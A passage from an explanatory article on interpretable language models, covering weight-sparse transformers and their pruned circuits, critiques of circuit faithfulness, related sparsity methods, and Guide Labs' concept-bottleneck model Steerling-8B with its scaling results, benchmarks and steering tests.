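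For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, the part of the network that performs the task. Each node in a circuit is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single point where a component reads or writes a channel of the running total. The edges are the nonzero weights that connect the nodes.

The search, called pruning, gives every node a switch. A node that is off is fixed at its average value over the training text, so it carries no information about the input. An algorithm adjusts the switches to reduce the error on the task plus a penalty for every node left on, then finds the smallest set of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15. At that loss, the circuit typically gives the right token a probability of about 86 percent, since e^(−0.15) = 0.86. The switches are the same for every example and every position, so the circuit has to work for the whole task.

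### Twelve nodes that close a string

The clearest circuit closes strings. The model sees an opening bracket and quotation mark followed by some text, and it has to end the string with the same kind of mark. The circuit works as follows:

1. At the opening mark, one channel signals a double quote and another signals a single quote.
2. Two neurons in the first layer read these channels. One neuron responds to double quotes and the other to single quotes.
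3. The neurons write to two new channels. Both of them add to the first channel, so it is positive at any opening quote and works as a quote detector. The double-quote neuron adds to the second channel and the single-quote neuron subtracts from it, so its sign gives the type of quote.
4. At the end of the string, a later attention head looks back for a position where the quote detector is positive. The head's query, which sets what it looks for, is a constant, so it looks for a quote regardless of the text in between.
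5. The head copies the quote type from that position and writes it to one last channel at the end of the string. A positive number makes the model predict a double quote, and a negative number makes it predict a single quote.

This takes nine edges: two into the neurons, four out of them, two into the head and one out of it. The 12 nodes are the two neurons, the head's query, key and value, and the seven points where these parts read from or write to a channel.

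OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, reports that the circuit still does the task when researchers remove the rest of the model, and that the model fails when they delete the circuit's few edges. The circuit's main parts have only 41 edges in total, so Gao and colleagues think someone could find it by following the weights, without having the task in mind.

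They also checked the nodes on ordinary training text. The last channel was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They chose that example because it was clear. Some of the circuit's other nodes also respond to unrelated things.

### Counting brackets by averaging

A second circuit determines whether to end a list with one closing bracket or, if the list is inside another list, two. It relies on a crude estimate of nesting depth. One attention head detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and writes the average to a channel that represents nesting depth. A second head acts as a threshold, making the model predict two brackets if the average is high enough.

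Suppose the detector outputs 1 at an opening bracket and 0 at any other token, and the threshold is 0.07. After 20 tokens, the average is 0.05 with one opening bracket and 0.10 with two, so the model gets both cases right. But if the list with two opening brackets runs to 40 tokens, its average also falls to 0.05, and the model closes it with only one bracket.

Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would make this mistake. The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, and its errors followed the value of the depth channel. They also predicted that extra opening brackets in a comment before a flat list would raise the average, and such a comment did make the model close a flat list with two brackets.

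Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. This suggests that they also use something like an average, although the evidence comes only from their outputs. The result is impressive for a readable model because researchers used its circuit to work out where to look for a fault that dense models share.

The circuit is more complicated than its diagram, which has seven nodes and four edges. To get that diagram, the researchers removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled two signals to compensate. The six channels they describe have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the neurons and attention channels they left out have another 1,217. They doubted that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task.

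The researchers only partly understood a third circuit, which determines whether a variable named "current" is a set or a string. One attention head copies the name to the place where the code assigns the variable its value. When the name appears again later, another head matches it to the copy and retrieves the type. The two-head program for letters and numbers works in much the same way. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day, and the researchers chose them because they looked simple.

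### Smaller circuits and much higher costs

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. At a fixed model size, increasing sparsity makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss, so the model becomes easier to read but less capable.

Larger models ease this trade-off. When the researchers added channels but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the loss fell and the circuits shrank. A wider model has more possible places for its nonzero weights and fewer of them per neuron. More training data also reduced the loss but generally made the circuits bigger.

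So far, making these models larger has helped only up to a point. Gao and colleagues could not keep their models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a year later Barez and colleagues still listed this as an unsolved problem.

Comparing models at equal loss also hides the capability gap, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as equally capable dense ones, both in training and in use. With the exponent of −0.05 from the earlier illustration, a dense model with the sparse model's compute would reach a loss 21 to 29 percent lower, which is a huge difference for language models.

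Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. Graphics processors get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. A sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered, so a block consists almost entirely of zeros, and fetching the weights one by one requires the slower part of the chip. Training is even less efficient because the computer also has to calculate adjustments for the zero weights to determine which ones should become nonzero again.

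Gao and colleagues suggest several ways to make this faster but think sparse models can never fully catch up. Even a chip designed for them would need extra wiring to carry each weight to the right place, which would leave less room for arithmetic. They conclude that nobody will be able to train a readable frontier model this way.

They also have doubts that faster chips wouldn't remove. Complex behaviour in a more capable model would produce enormous circuits, which people might need other AI systems to understand. Capable models may even do some things in ways that have no simple description. In a comment on Leo Gao's announcement of the paper (2025) on the AI Alignment Forum, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo similarly said that a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

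### Using sparse models to study dense ones

The sparse transformer is thus mainly a research tool for its inventors. In a post titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao wrote that having to train a new model is a downside, but one the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

The team proposes two uses for sparse models. One is to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020. If dense and sparse models tend to learn the same kinds of circuits, researchers could catalogue these and look for them in frontier models. The tokens that are hard for sparse models to predict are mostly hard for dense ones too, which is some evidence that the two are similar. The other use is to train a sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or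 refusing requests, and link it to a frontier model.

The link consists of a *bridge* at each layer. One part of the bridge converts the dense model's running total into the sparse model's, and another part converts it back. The researchers train the sparse model and the bridges together so that one model can take over from the other partway through a computation and still predict nearly the same next token as the dense model.

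They tried this with two small four-layer models. In the sparse model, they found the channel that encodes the type of quotation mark. They then gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote, and used the bridge to change its running total as if that channel had signalled a single quote. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second test, meant to make the model end a line with a colon, worked less well. A sparse model connected in this way is a surrogate, so its faithfulness to the dense model is again in question.

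We may also be able to get sparse connections from a dense model instead of training a sparse one from scratch. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a table of weights with the product of two sparse tables. This creates a new set of units between the two tables, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs. They did this to all 48 attention and neuron tables in the smallest version of GPT-2, leaving 26.8 million nonzero weights, and then fine-tuned those weights.

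The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. Their method used 21 million tokens, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because OpenAI had 35 billion tokens of training text and Yan and colleagues left out the limit on how many units can be active at once. About a third of the weights in these models were nonzero, so they were also far denser than OpenAI's sparsest ones. In larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, the researchers replaced only one table at a time.

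*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) presents a more limited method, which makes an existing model's attention patterns sparse without raising its pretraining loss but mostly leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

### Circuits that solve a nonsense task

The most serious criticism concerns pruning. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Drori trained small sparse models on children's stories. He reproduced the main finding on two of three tasks, where the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable, but Drori found several signs that they didn't match what the full models were doing.

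Drori tested pruning on a nonsense task. The model normally completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and a similar sentence about Mia with "she". Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, a pattern the model had no reason to have learned. Pruning still found a circuit that was more than 95 percent accurate, though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. If pruning can find a circuit for something the model doesn't do, parts of the circuits it finds for real tasks may also be artifacts of pruning.

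Some nodes also behaved differently after pruning. One was negative for female names in the pruned circuit but positive for male names in the full model. In another circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, but in the full model it focused on the name.

The changes can lead to wrong predictions about new inputs. In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", a model can choose the pronoun using the first name's gender or the opposite of the second name's gender. Both rules work when the two people have different genders. Drori pruned one model 100 times on such sentences, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used the second rule, so they failed when both people had the same gender. In those cases the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent. It can't have been relying on the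 second rule, but someone who read only the circuit would have expected the full model to fail too.

Part of the explanation may be that transformers repeatedly rescale their signals to a standard size. Switching off most of the nodes weakens the signals, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left, and a few nodes can do a job that took many in the full model. When Drori held the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They then gave better answers about same-gender pairs in one model but worse answers in another, so the rescaling can't be the whole problem.

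Drori also set the unused nodes to zero instead of their averages, because this gave smaller circuits. Using averages might have been more faithful, but the pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes. In a reply, a researcher who seems to be from the OpenAI team called the evidence of changing roles "very crisp" but was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, since the team had generally found the opposite.

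Another commenter had seen similar problems with a different way of breaking models into parts. With enough nodes to choose from, pruning can switch off important nodes that happen to cancel each other out, and so produce almost any answer. The commenter's remedy is to have an adversary switch back on whichever discarded nodes hurt the circuit most. A circuit that still works then doesn't depend on a lucky cancellation. The adversary needs some limits, or it could break good circuits by exploiting random noise.

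A third commenter objected that the results might be less damning than they look. The commenter argued that if you search through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal, you will eventually find one that works as a screw, but that doesn't mean looking at a real screw tells you nothing about its purpose. The commenter was thinking of the known finding that random networks contain small parts that learn well. Drori answered that those parts still need training, whereas pruning had found parts that already worked, and the commenter conceded the point.

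Drori concluded that the pruning method is flawed, but that this is little evidence for or against training sparse models. The bracket circuit is fairly safe from the criticism, because Gao and colleagues confirmed its predictions on the full model. The 16-fold difference in circuit size is less certain. The same flaw would shrink dense circuits too, so a better method could make the difference larger or smaller, and Drori suggested testing this next. Gao and colleagues had admitted that their circuits would not pass the strictest tests of faithfulness. The amount of sparsity may also affect what researchers find. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes an experiment that measures this effect, with three separately trained models at each level of sparsity.

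### Reading one weight at a time

Examining single weights in the full model avoids the problem, without choosing a task or pruning anything. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change most. They give these passages to a language model, which writes 100 short Python functions, each an attempt to describe when the weight matters. One function returns "true" if the current token is "import" or "from".

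They then test each function by removing the weight everywhere except where the function returns "true". Suppose removing the weight completely raises the model's loss by 0.0010, but keeping it only in the predicted places limits the increase to 0.0001. The function has located 90 percent of the weight's effect. Keeping the weight only in the other places should raise the loss almost as much as removing it completely. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function reaches at least 75 percent on both tests while returning "true" for at most half of the text. The score must also hold on ten samples of new text.

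| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they share a design and training text. The sparse model's pass rate is about six times the dense model's. Among weights with a large effect on the loss, roughly a quarter passed in the sparse models. The percentages depend on which language model writes the functions, but the four models under study ranked in the same order with each of the four function-writing models the researchers tried.

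Even in the sparse models, most of the nonzero weights failed. Some may have a clear purpose that a short Python function can't express, such as responding to any word that refers to a person. One weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. It failed badly when the functions could use only the current token, and passed only when they could also use up to eight earlier tokens. The test also identifies when a weight matters but not what it does then, so passing is fairly weak evidence that a weight is readable.

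### Fewer edges, but not fewer nodes

Many people would like to get the same benefit with less compute by training a dense model and then deleting its smallest weights. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on transformers that classify photographs. Zhang removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights, retrained the models to recover some accuracy, and extracted circuits for 100 classes, such as the American alligator. The extraction included a safeguard against the rescaling effect that Drori found.

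The circuits in the pruned models had about three to nine times fewer weights than those in the original, but slightly more nodes (15.6 to 15.9 percent of the model's total, compared with 15.0 percent). Deleting most of a model's weights leaves fewer weights in any circuit, even if the decision remains as complicated as before. The individual neurons were no clearer. The most important neurons separated their class from others with a score of 0.85 in the original model and 0.79 after pruning 70 percent of the weights (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Retraining without pruning reduced the score to 0.77, so the retraining probably caused the drop.

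This raises a question about OpenAI's 16-fold figure, which also counts edges. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on most tasks, but those comparisons lacked Zhang's safeguard, and Zhang found that omitting it can make the circuits of pruned models look smaller than they are. Zhang thinks training a sparse model and pruning a dense one may really differ, because sparse training can shape the computation around the few available connections, while pruning only removes parts of a computation that has already formed. Nobody has yet trained a sparse version of the same image classifier from scratch to test this.

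### Sparse neurons in a dense network

Another option is to limit how many neurons can be active instead of setting weights to zero. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can affect the output at any position.

A language model tested how clear the neurons were. It described each of 100 neurons from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to guess which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. It was right 86.6 percent of the time for the Sparse Transformer, compared with 60.5 percent for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7 percent for a dense model with the same number of neurons. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. So limiting activity made the neurons clearer than adding neurons alone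 did.

The sparse model had 8,192 neurons per layer, eight times as many as the dense model with the same loss. The researchers estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. Nobody has tested whether this holds in large models.

The circuits were also small. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98 percent, and 11 neurons are enough to reproduce 95 percent of that probability. Some of these neurons respond to hunger. When the researchers set one of them to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. In 15 other examples, the median circuit had 12 neurons. But each circuit explains only one prompt, whereas OpenAI's circuits cover a whole task. The researchers also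 set all neurons outside the circuit to zero, so Drori's concerns apply here too.

Even when it is clear what a neuron responds to, the neuron can still have thousands of connections. Sparse weights make it easier to follow how one neuron affects the next. The Sparse Transformer instead limits neuron activity, which makes it easier to say what each neuron responds to. Gao and colleagues found that their models benefit from a little of both, but that limiting activity too much worsens the trade-off between capability and readability.

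### Small circuits in ordinary neurons

Dense models may be less tangled than this work assumes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model with eight billion parameters. The task was to match a verb to its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does", not "do". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choices almost perfectly, and switching them off removed nearly all of its ability to choose correctly.

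Earlier studies had made dense models look worse partly because they measured the output of each block of neurons, in which the contributions of individual neurons have already mixed. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better estimate of each neuron's influence then made them as small as circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to separate a model's concepts.

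The researchers also studied prompts that ask for the capital of the state containing a given city. Small groups of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and changing these neurons' activity changed the answer.

These results weaken the case for using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on a sparse model, at least if the aim is only to find a small set of neurons behind a behaviour. They don't make a dense model readable, since each of the 200 neurons still has thousands of connections and may have other functions in other sentences. The commenter who proposed the adversary also suspected that recent work on neurons has the same weakness as Drori's circuits, but hadn't checked.

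## A language model built around named concepts

Researchers who study sparse networks have to work out after training what each neuron or weight does. With a *concept bottleneck*, designers instead choose a list of named concepts first, and the network must pass its information through them before it gives an output. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable AI systems, used this idea in Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. The company released the model's weights in February 2026 and a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in June.

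The technical report concludes that the concepts reduce performance by a small, fixed amount, however large the model gets. That would be a far smaller loss than with weight-sparse transformers. The company behind the report has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it offers Steerling-8B to users through a product called Clarity. Steerling-8B is analyzable in its last step, where people can read how the contributions of concepts add up to a prediction. An ordinary transformer does everything before that step.

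### Concept bottlenecks before Steerling-8B

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020 for classification. A network estimates how strongly each named concept is present in the input, and a simple function, such as a weighted sum, turns those estimates into an answer. Suppose a bird classifier gives a photograph 0.9 for "red breast" and 0.6 for "hooked beak", and the score for "robin" is three times the first estimate minus twice the second. The score is 2.7 − 1.2 = 1.5. A birdwatcher who sees that the beak is straight can set the second estimate to zero, which raises the score to 2.7.

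Training such a model requires labels for every concept as well as for the answer. The names can also become misleading. For example, a concept called "sports" might also come to carry information about gender, because that helps the model predict the answer. The sum would still be correct, but anyone who relied on the name would misunderstand the sum. Researchers call this *concept leakage*.

Language is harder than classification because no list of concepts covers everything that affects the next word. Earlier concept bottlenecks for language used far fewer concepts than Steerling-8B. In 2025, Sun and colleagues had ChatGPT define concepts for particular tasks, such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. Backpack language models, from 2023, gave each word several vectors for its different senses instead of using named concepts. Aya Ismail, a co-founder of Guide Labs,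 and others extended bottlenecks to models that generate data, and let the models learn extra concepts without labels to represent whatever the named ones missed. Guide Labs says its team also built an earlier bottleneck language model for protein design.

### Labelling 1.5 trillion tokens

To train a general language model this way, the researchers needed concept labels for all of its training text. They built a system called Atlas to produce them:

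1. Atlas took 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code, and cut them into 44 million short passages. A language model gave each passage 10 to 15 tags. A passage about rare creatures in a Pokémon game got "gaming", "shiny-mechanics" and "informational-guide", among others.
2. It grouped the 14 million different tags by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up together. It discarded incoherent groups, had the language model name and describe the rest, and merged near-duplicates.
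3. It trained a smaller model to recognise the resulting concepts, and ran that model on all 11 billion passages of the training text, about 1.5 trillion tokens.

The final list has 33,732 concepts. Almost all are topics, and 38 percent fall under science. About 80 describe tone, 38 cover references to demographic groups, and 8 relate to AI alignment.

The labels are rough. A language model rated how well they fitted passages that the labelling model hadn't trained on, and the average was 2.94 on a scale where 2 means weakly present and 3 means moderately present. One reason for caution is that the same language model had written the original tags, but people who rated small samples from the first two steps gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the model did.

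A label also shows only that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, not where. Steerling-8B therefore estimates the concept's probability at each token it has to predict, and training compares the label with the probability that the concept appears at least once. If the estimates at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.

### Splitting a prediction into three parts

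Most language models write one token at a time from left to right. Steerling-8B is a *diffusion* language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts blank, and the model can fill it in any order. The researchers preferred this design partly because a concept usually spans several words.

At each position, a transformer with 32 layers produces a final list of 4,096 numbers, h. An ordinary model would multiply h by a stored list of weights for each token in its vocabulary to get that token's score. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

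h = k + u + r.

The first part, k, comes from the known concepts, meaning the 33,732 that Atlas named. Each one has its own stored list of numbers, and k adds up these lists in proportion to how strongly the model detects each concept. The second part, u, does the same for 101,196 *unknown* concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual, r, is whatever remains. Multiplying by a token's weights w gives

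score = k·w + u·w + r·w,

so the three contributions add up exactly to the token's score. The first two split further into one number per concept. The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at any position, so a reader has no more than 160 to look through.

In an invented example, the known concepts contribute 2.1 to the score for the word "deposit", the unknown concepts contribute 1.5, and the residual contributes 0.4, for a total of 4.0. If the model detects the concept of landlord and tenant law at a strength of 0.9, and that concept adds 2.0 to the score at full strength, then the concept accounts for 1.8 of the 2.1 from known concepts.

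The researchers summarise such splits with *concept contribution*, the share of the score that comes from known and unknown concepts together. In this example it is 3.6/4.0, or 90 percent. But named concepts supply only 52.5 percent of the score, and concepts that had no names when the model learned them supply 37.5 percent.

The measure also ignores whether a contribution is positive or negative. If the unknown concepts contributed −1.5 instead, the score would be 1.0 and the residual would supply 40 percent of it, but the measured concept contribution would still be 90 percent.

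On held-out text, Steerling-8B had a concept contribution of 0.876. The share from named concepts must be smaller, possibly much smaller.

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how the company names unknown concepts afterwards, by looking at which tokens each one promotes most. Some are easy to recognise, such as one for British spellings, one for words for "you" in six languages, and one for broken text encoding. Unknown concepts mostly scored 0.20 to 0.30 on a measure of coherence that the company calculated from the model's representations, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for known concepts. Naming a concept from its top tokens is a post-hoc explanation, so the name is a guess that may not faithfully describe what the concept does, although the number the concept adds to a score is exact.

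### Making the concepts do the work

The exact sum is no evidence that the concepts matter. The residual is whatever is left over, so the parts would add up even if the model filled in concepts at random. Training therefore has to push the model to rely on its concepts, which it does in several ways:

- One penalty makes the known concepts match the Atlas labels.
- Another makes the unknown concepts reproduce what is left of h after subtracting the correctly labelled known concepts. This shrinks the residual.
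- A third discourages correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that they don't carry the same information.
- Training randomly drops the residual, so that the model can't depend on it too heavily. The rate was 10 percent at first and 30 percent later.
- For much of training, the correct labels often replace the model's own estimates of the known concepts. This makes it harder for the model to use a concept to carry unrelated information.

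A small experiment showed how much the last measure matters. The researchers trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters and phased out the correct labels early. It predicted text as well as before, but a rating of how well its concepts matched their names levelled off near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when correct labels continued to replace half of the estimates. A model can evidently predict text just as well with badly named concepts, so we can't use its performance to judge whether the names are right.

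The surest way to make a model predict only through concepts is to have no residual. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described such a design in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. They compared small, medium and large models with and without concepts, found that their learning curves almost overlapped, and called interpretability a "fixed tax".

The technical report's own test was much less favourable. A model with about 1.5 billion parameters had a higher loss throughout training without the residual than with it. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings, it scored about 31 percent without the residual and 36 percent with it. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so removing the residual eliminated almost half of the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers considered this drop too large and kept the residual.

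By contrast, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' announcement of the release of the weights, reports that deleting the residual from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. Both results could be right. The model may need the residual while it is learning and depend on it less afterwards, especially since training prepares it to work without the residual. A benchmark score can also stay the same when a model's probabilities get worse, as long as the model still ranks the right answer first.

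### Four families of models

The main evidence on whether adding concepts hurts performance comes from a scaling study. The researchers trained left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without concepts, on the same kind of text. For each family, they trained models of four to six sizes at each of four compute budgets, estimated the best size and its loss at each budget, and fitted power laws to the four results. The table gives the exponents, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

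| Family | Loss | Best number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 0.503 (0.442 to 0.598) |

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* concludes from these fits that adding concepts shifts the exponents by a small, fixed offset and imposes no growing penalty.

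With a fixed difference between exponents, however, the performance gap changes as compute increases. Taken literally, the table shows the models with concepts improving faster. Each thousandfold increase in compute would lower their loss relative to that of the ordinary models by about 7 percent for left-to-right models and 12 percent for diffusion models, so the models with concepts would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

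The researchers don't believe this either. They point out that the list of concepts is the same size in every model, so it affects the smallest ones most. The smallest transformer has 9 million parameters, and its concept module adds 74 million, or 89 percent of the total. The share is about 5 percent in the largest size they list and 4 percent in Steerling-8B. The module therefore puts small models at a greater disadvantage than large ones, which makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is.

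This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the conclusion. If routing predictions through concepts reduced performance more in larger models, the fading handicap would hide that effect, and the study can't separate the two. A better test would compare only models large enough for the concept module to be a small part of both the parameters and the compute.

The technical report lists compute budgets for the four families ranging from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, although it describes the range as three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, nearly 250 times the largest of these budgets.

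The study's other estimates are too uncertain to show what happens beyond that range. The researchers also fitted curves that level off at a minimum possible loss. For left-to-right models, this minimum is 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them, which would be a very large advantage for concepts if these estimates were reliable. For diffusion models with concepts, it is 1.94, with an interval from 0.14 to 2.47.

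The table's exponent for diffusion models with concepts, 0.503, is somewhat doubtful. It comes from the June version of the technical report. The later version leaves that cell blank, and an appendix gives 0.686 in the text but 0.503 in a table. With a thousand times more compute, the best model would be 32 times larger if the exponent is 0.503 and 114 times larger if it is 0.686.

### Forecasting the large model

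The researchers used the small models to forecast Steerling-8B's loss. The curve that levels off predicted 2.61, much closer to the actual loss of 2.72 than the plain power law's prediction of 2.25. The actual loss was still 4 percent higher than the curve predicted. With the illustrative exponent of −0.05 used earlier to convert loss into compute, closing a gap of that size would take about 2.3 times as much compute.

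The forecast shows that researchers can roughly predict how a large model with concepts will perform, but measuring how much the concepts reduce performance at that size would require an otherwise identical model without them. The technical report doesn't include one. Training one would have been expensive, since the main training run took 320 graphics processors about three weeks.

The forecasts for the concepts themselves were mixed. The curve fitted to compute alone predicted a concept contribution of 0.915, but the actual figure was 0.876. The residual's share was therefore 12.4 percent, nearly half again as large as the predicted 8.5 percent. A second forecast, which considered model size and amount of training text separately, was 0.844. The overlap between known and unknown concepts, where lower is better, was 1.55. The first method had predicted 2.16 and the second 0.62.

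### How Steerling-8B compares with other models

The researchers had no control and compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size from other developers. They used seven benchmarks, two of which test mathematics. The last column excludes those two.

| Model | Training compute | Average, all seven | Average without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 64.0 |
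| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 71.1 |

The technical report describes Steerling-8B as within about 10 percent of these models on average. This is roughly correct, since the six models average 57.8. But the average includes both a 7 percent lead over LLaMA2 and a 23 percent deficit against OLMo 2, which used only a quarter of LLaMA3's compute.

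Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes from its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It scored 44.4 percent, compared with 13.1 percent for LLaMA2 and 17.4 percent for DeepSeek. A final stage of training that included extra mathematics had raised its score from 14.0 percent. Its average on the other five benchmarks is the lowest of the seven models.

LLaDA is the closest to a control for Steerling-8B, because both are diffusion models of about the same size. LLaDA used about twice the compute and scored 10 points higher on average. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects, LLaDA scored 65.9 percent and Steerling-8B scored 46.4. The two models trained on different text, so we can't attribute the gap to the concepts.

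The gap may partly reflect mistakes unrelated to concepts. During the main training run, the researchers gradually hid more of the text, until the model had too little context to learn from. Its MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak. They also noticed only at the end that the training text contained too little mathematics and code. The final stage repaired much of the damage, but a better-planned run might have produced a stronger model.

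After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 percent on a different set of six benchmarks. It scored higher than LLaMA2 (27.9), but lower than DeepSeek (37.4) and far lower than LLaDA, LLaMA3 and OLMo 2 (51.7 to 55.4). All of these models perform well below the frontier models of 2026.

### Whether the concepts fit their names

In their small models, the researchers measured the concept contribution, the overlap between known and unknown concepts, how accurately the model detects concepts, and how well each concept matches its name. All four measures of interpretability improved with more compute. They conclude that by these measures the model becomes easier to understand as it grows.

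Steerling-8B's concept-detection error of 0.002 is less impressive than it looks, because it is averaged over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. Atlas's labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each passage in a held-out sample. If eight is typical, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability regardless of the text would have an error of about 0.0022. Guide Labs reports a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2 percent for detecting known concepts in new text.

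The researchers checked the names by asking a language model to compare each concept's label with the tokens that the concept promotes most. Steerling-8B averaged 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a significant number of the tokens are off topic and 4 means there is only minor noise. The match with names improved mainly with more training text, while detection improved mainly with larger models, so a developer with a fixed budget can't maximise both.

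They also ran a study with people. For each concept, they listed the words that appear unusually often in passages with that label. For example, a word that appears in 20 percent of those passages but only 0.1 percent of all passages would rank near the top. In the first phase, nine people saw such lists for 100 concepts and wrote a name for each. The participants rated 55 percent of the lists they saw as clearly forming a recognisable concept, 27 percent as borderline and 17 percent as incoherent.

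In the second phase, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

Atlas's names were therefore at least as good as those people wrote from the same lists. This is evidence that a language model can name groups of passages sensibly. But the study covered a tiny part of the list, and it tested names against words in the training text. It didn't test whether Steerling-8B's internal version of a concept responds to what its name describes, so it can't rule out leakage.

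Training can also undo some of the separation between concepts. Overlap between the known and unknown parts rose from 1.55 after the final stage of general training to 2.86 after instruction training, higher than at any earlier stage reported. The researchers suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in conversations, where a question and its answer can involve different ones. The concept contribution and the match with names both improved slightly during instruction training.

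### Steering

If the model uses its concepts, changing one should change what it writes. To steer Steerling-8B, the researchers add a concept's stored list of numbers to the transformer's running total while it generates text. In one test they chose 72 concepts at random, and a language model gave each result two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either is low.

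| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before extra training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after extra training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but it produced much worse text. Even after extra training, steering only about matched the combined score from prompting the earlier version of the model.

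Before the extra training, roughly a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly the researchers pushed them. The model's original training had not included added concepts, so it had no way to respond to them. The exact sum at the output was therefore not enough to make the model controllable. The researchers had to train it separately to activate an added concept and to favour words that express it. This extra training had little effect on its benchmark scores.

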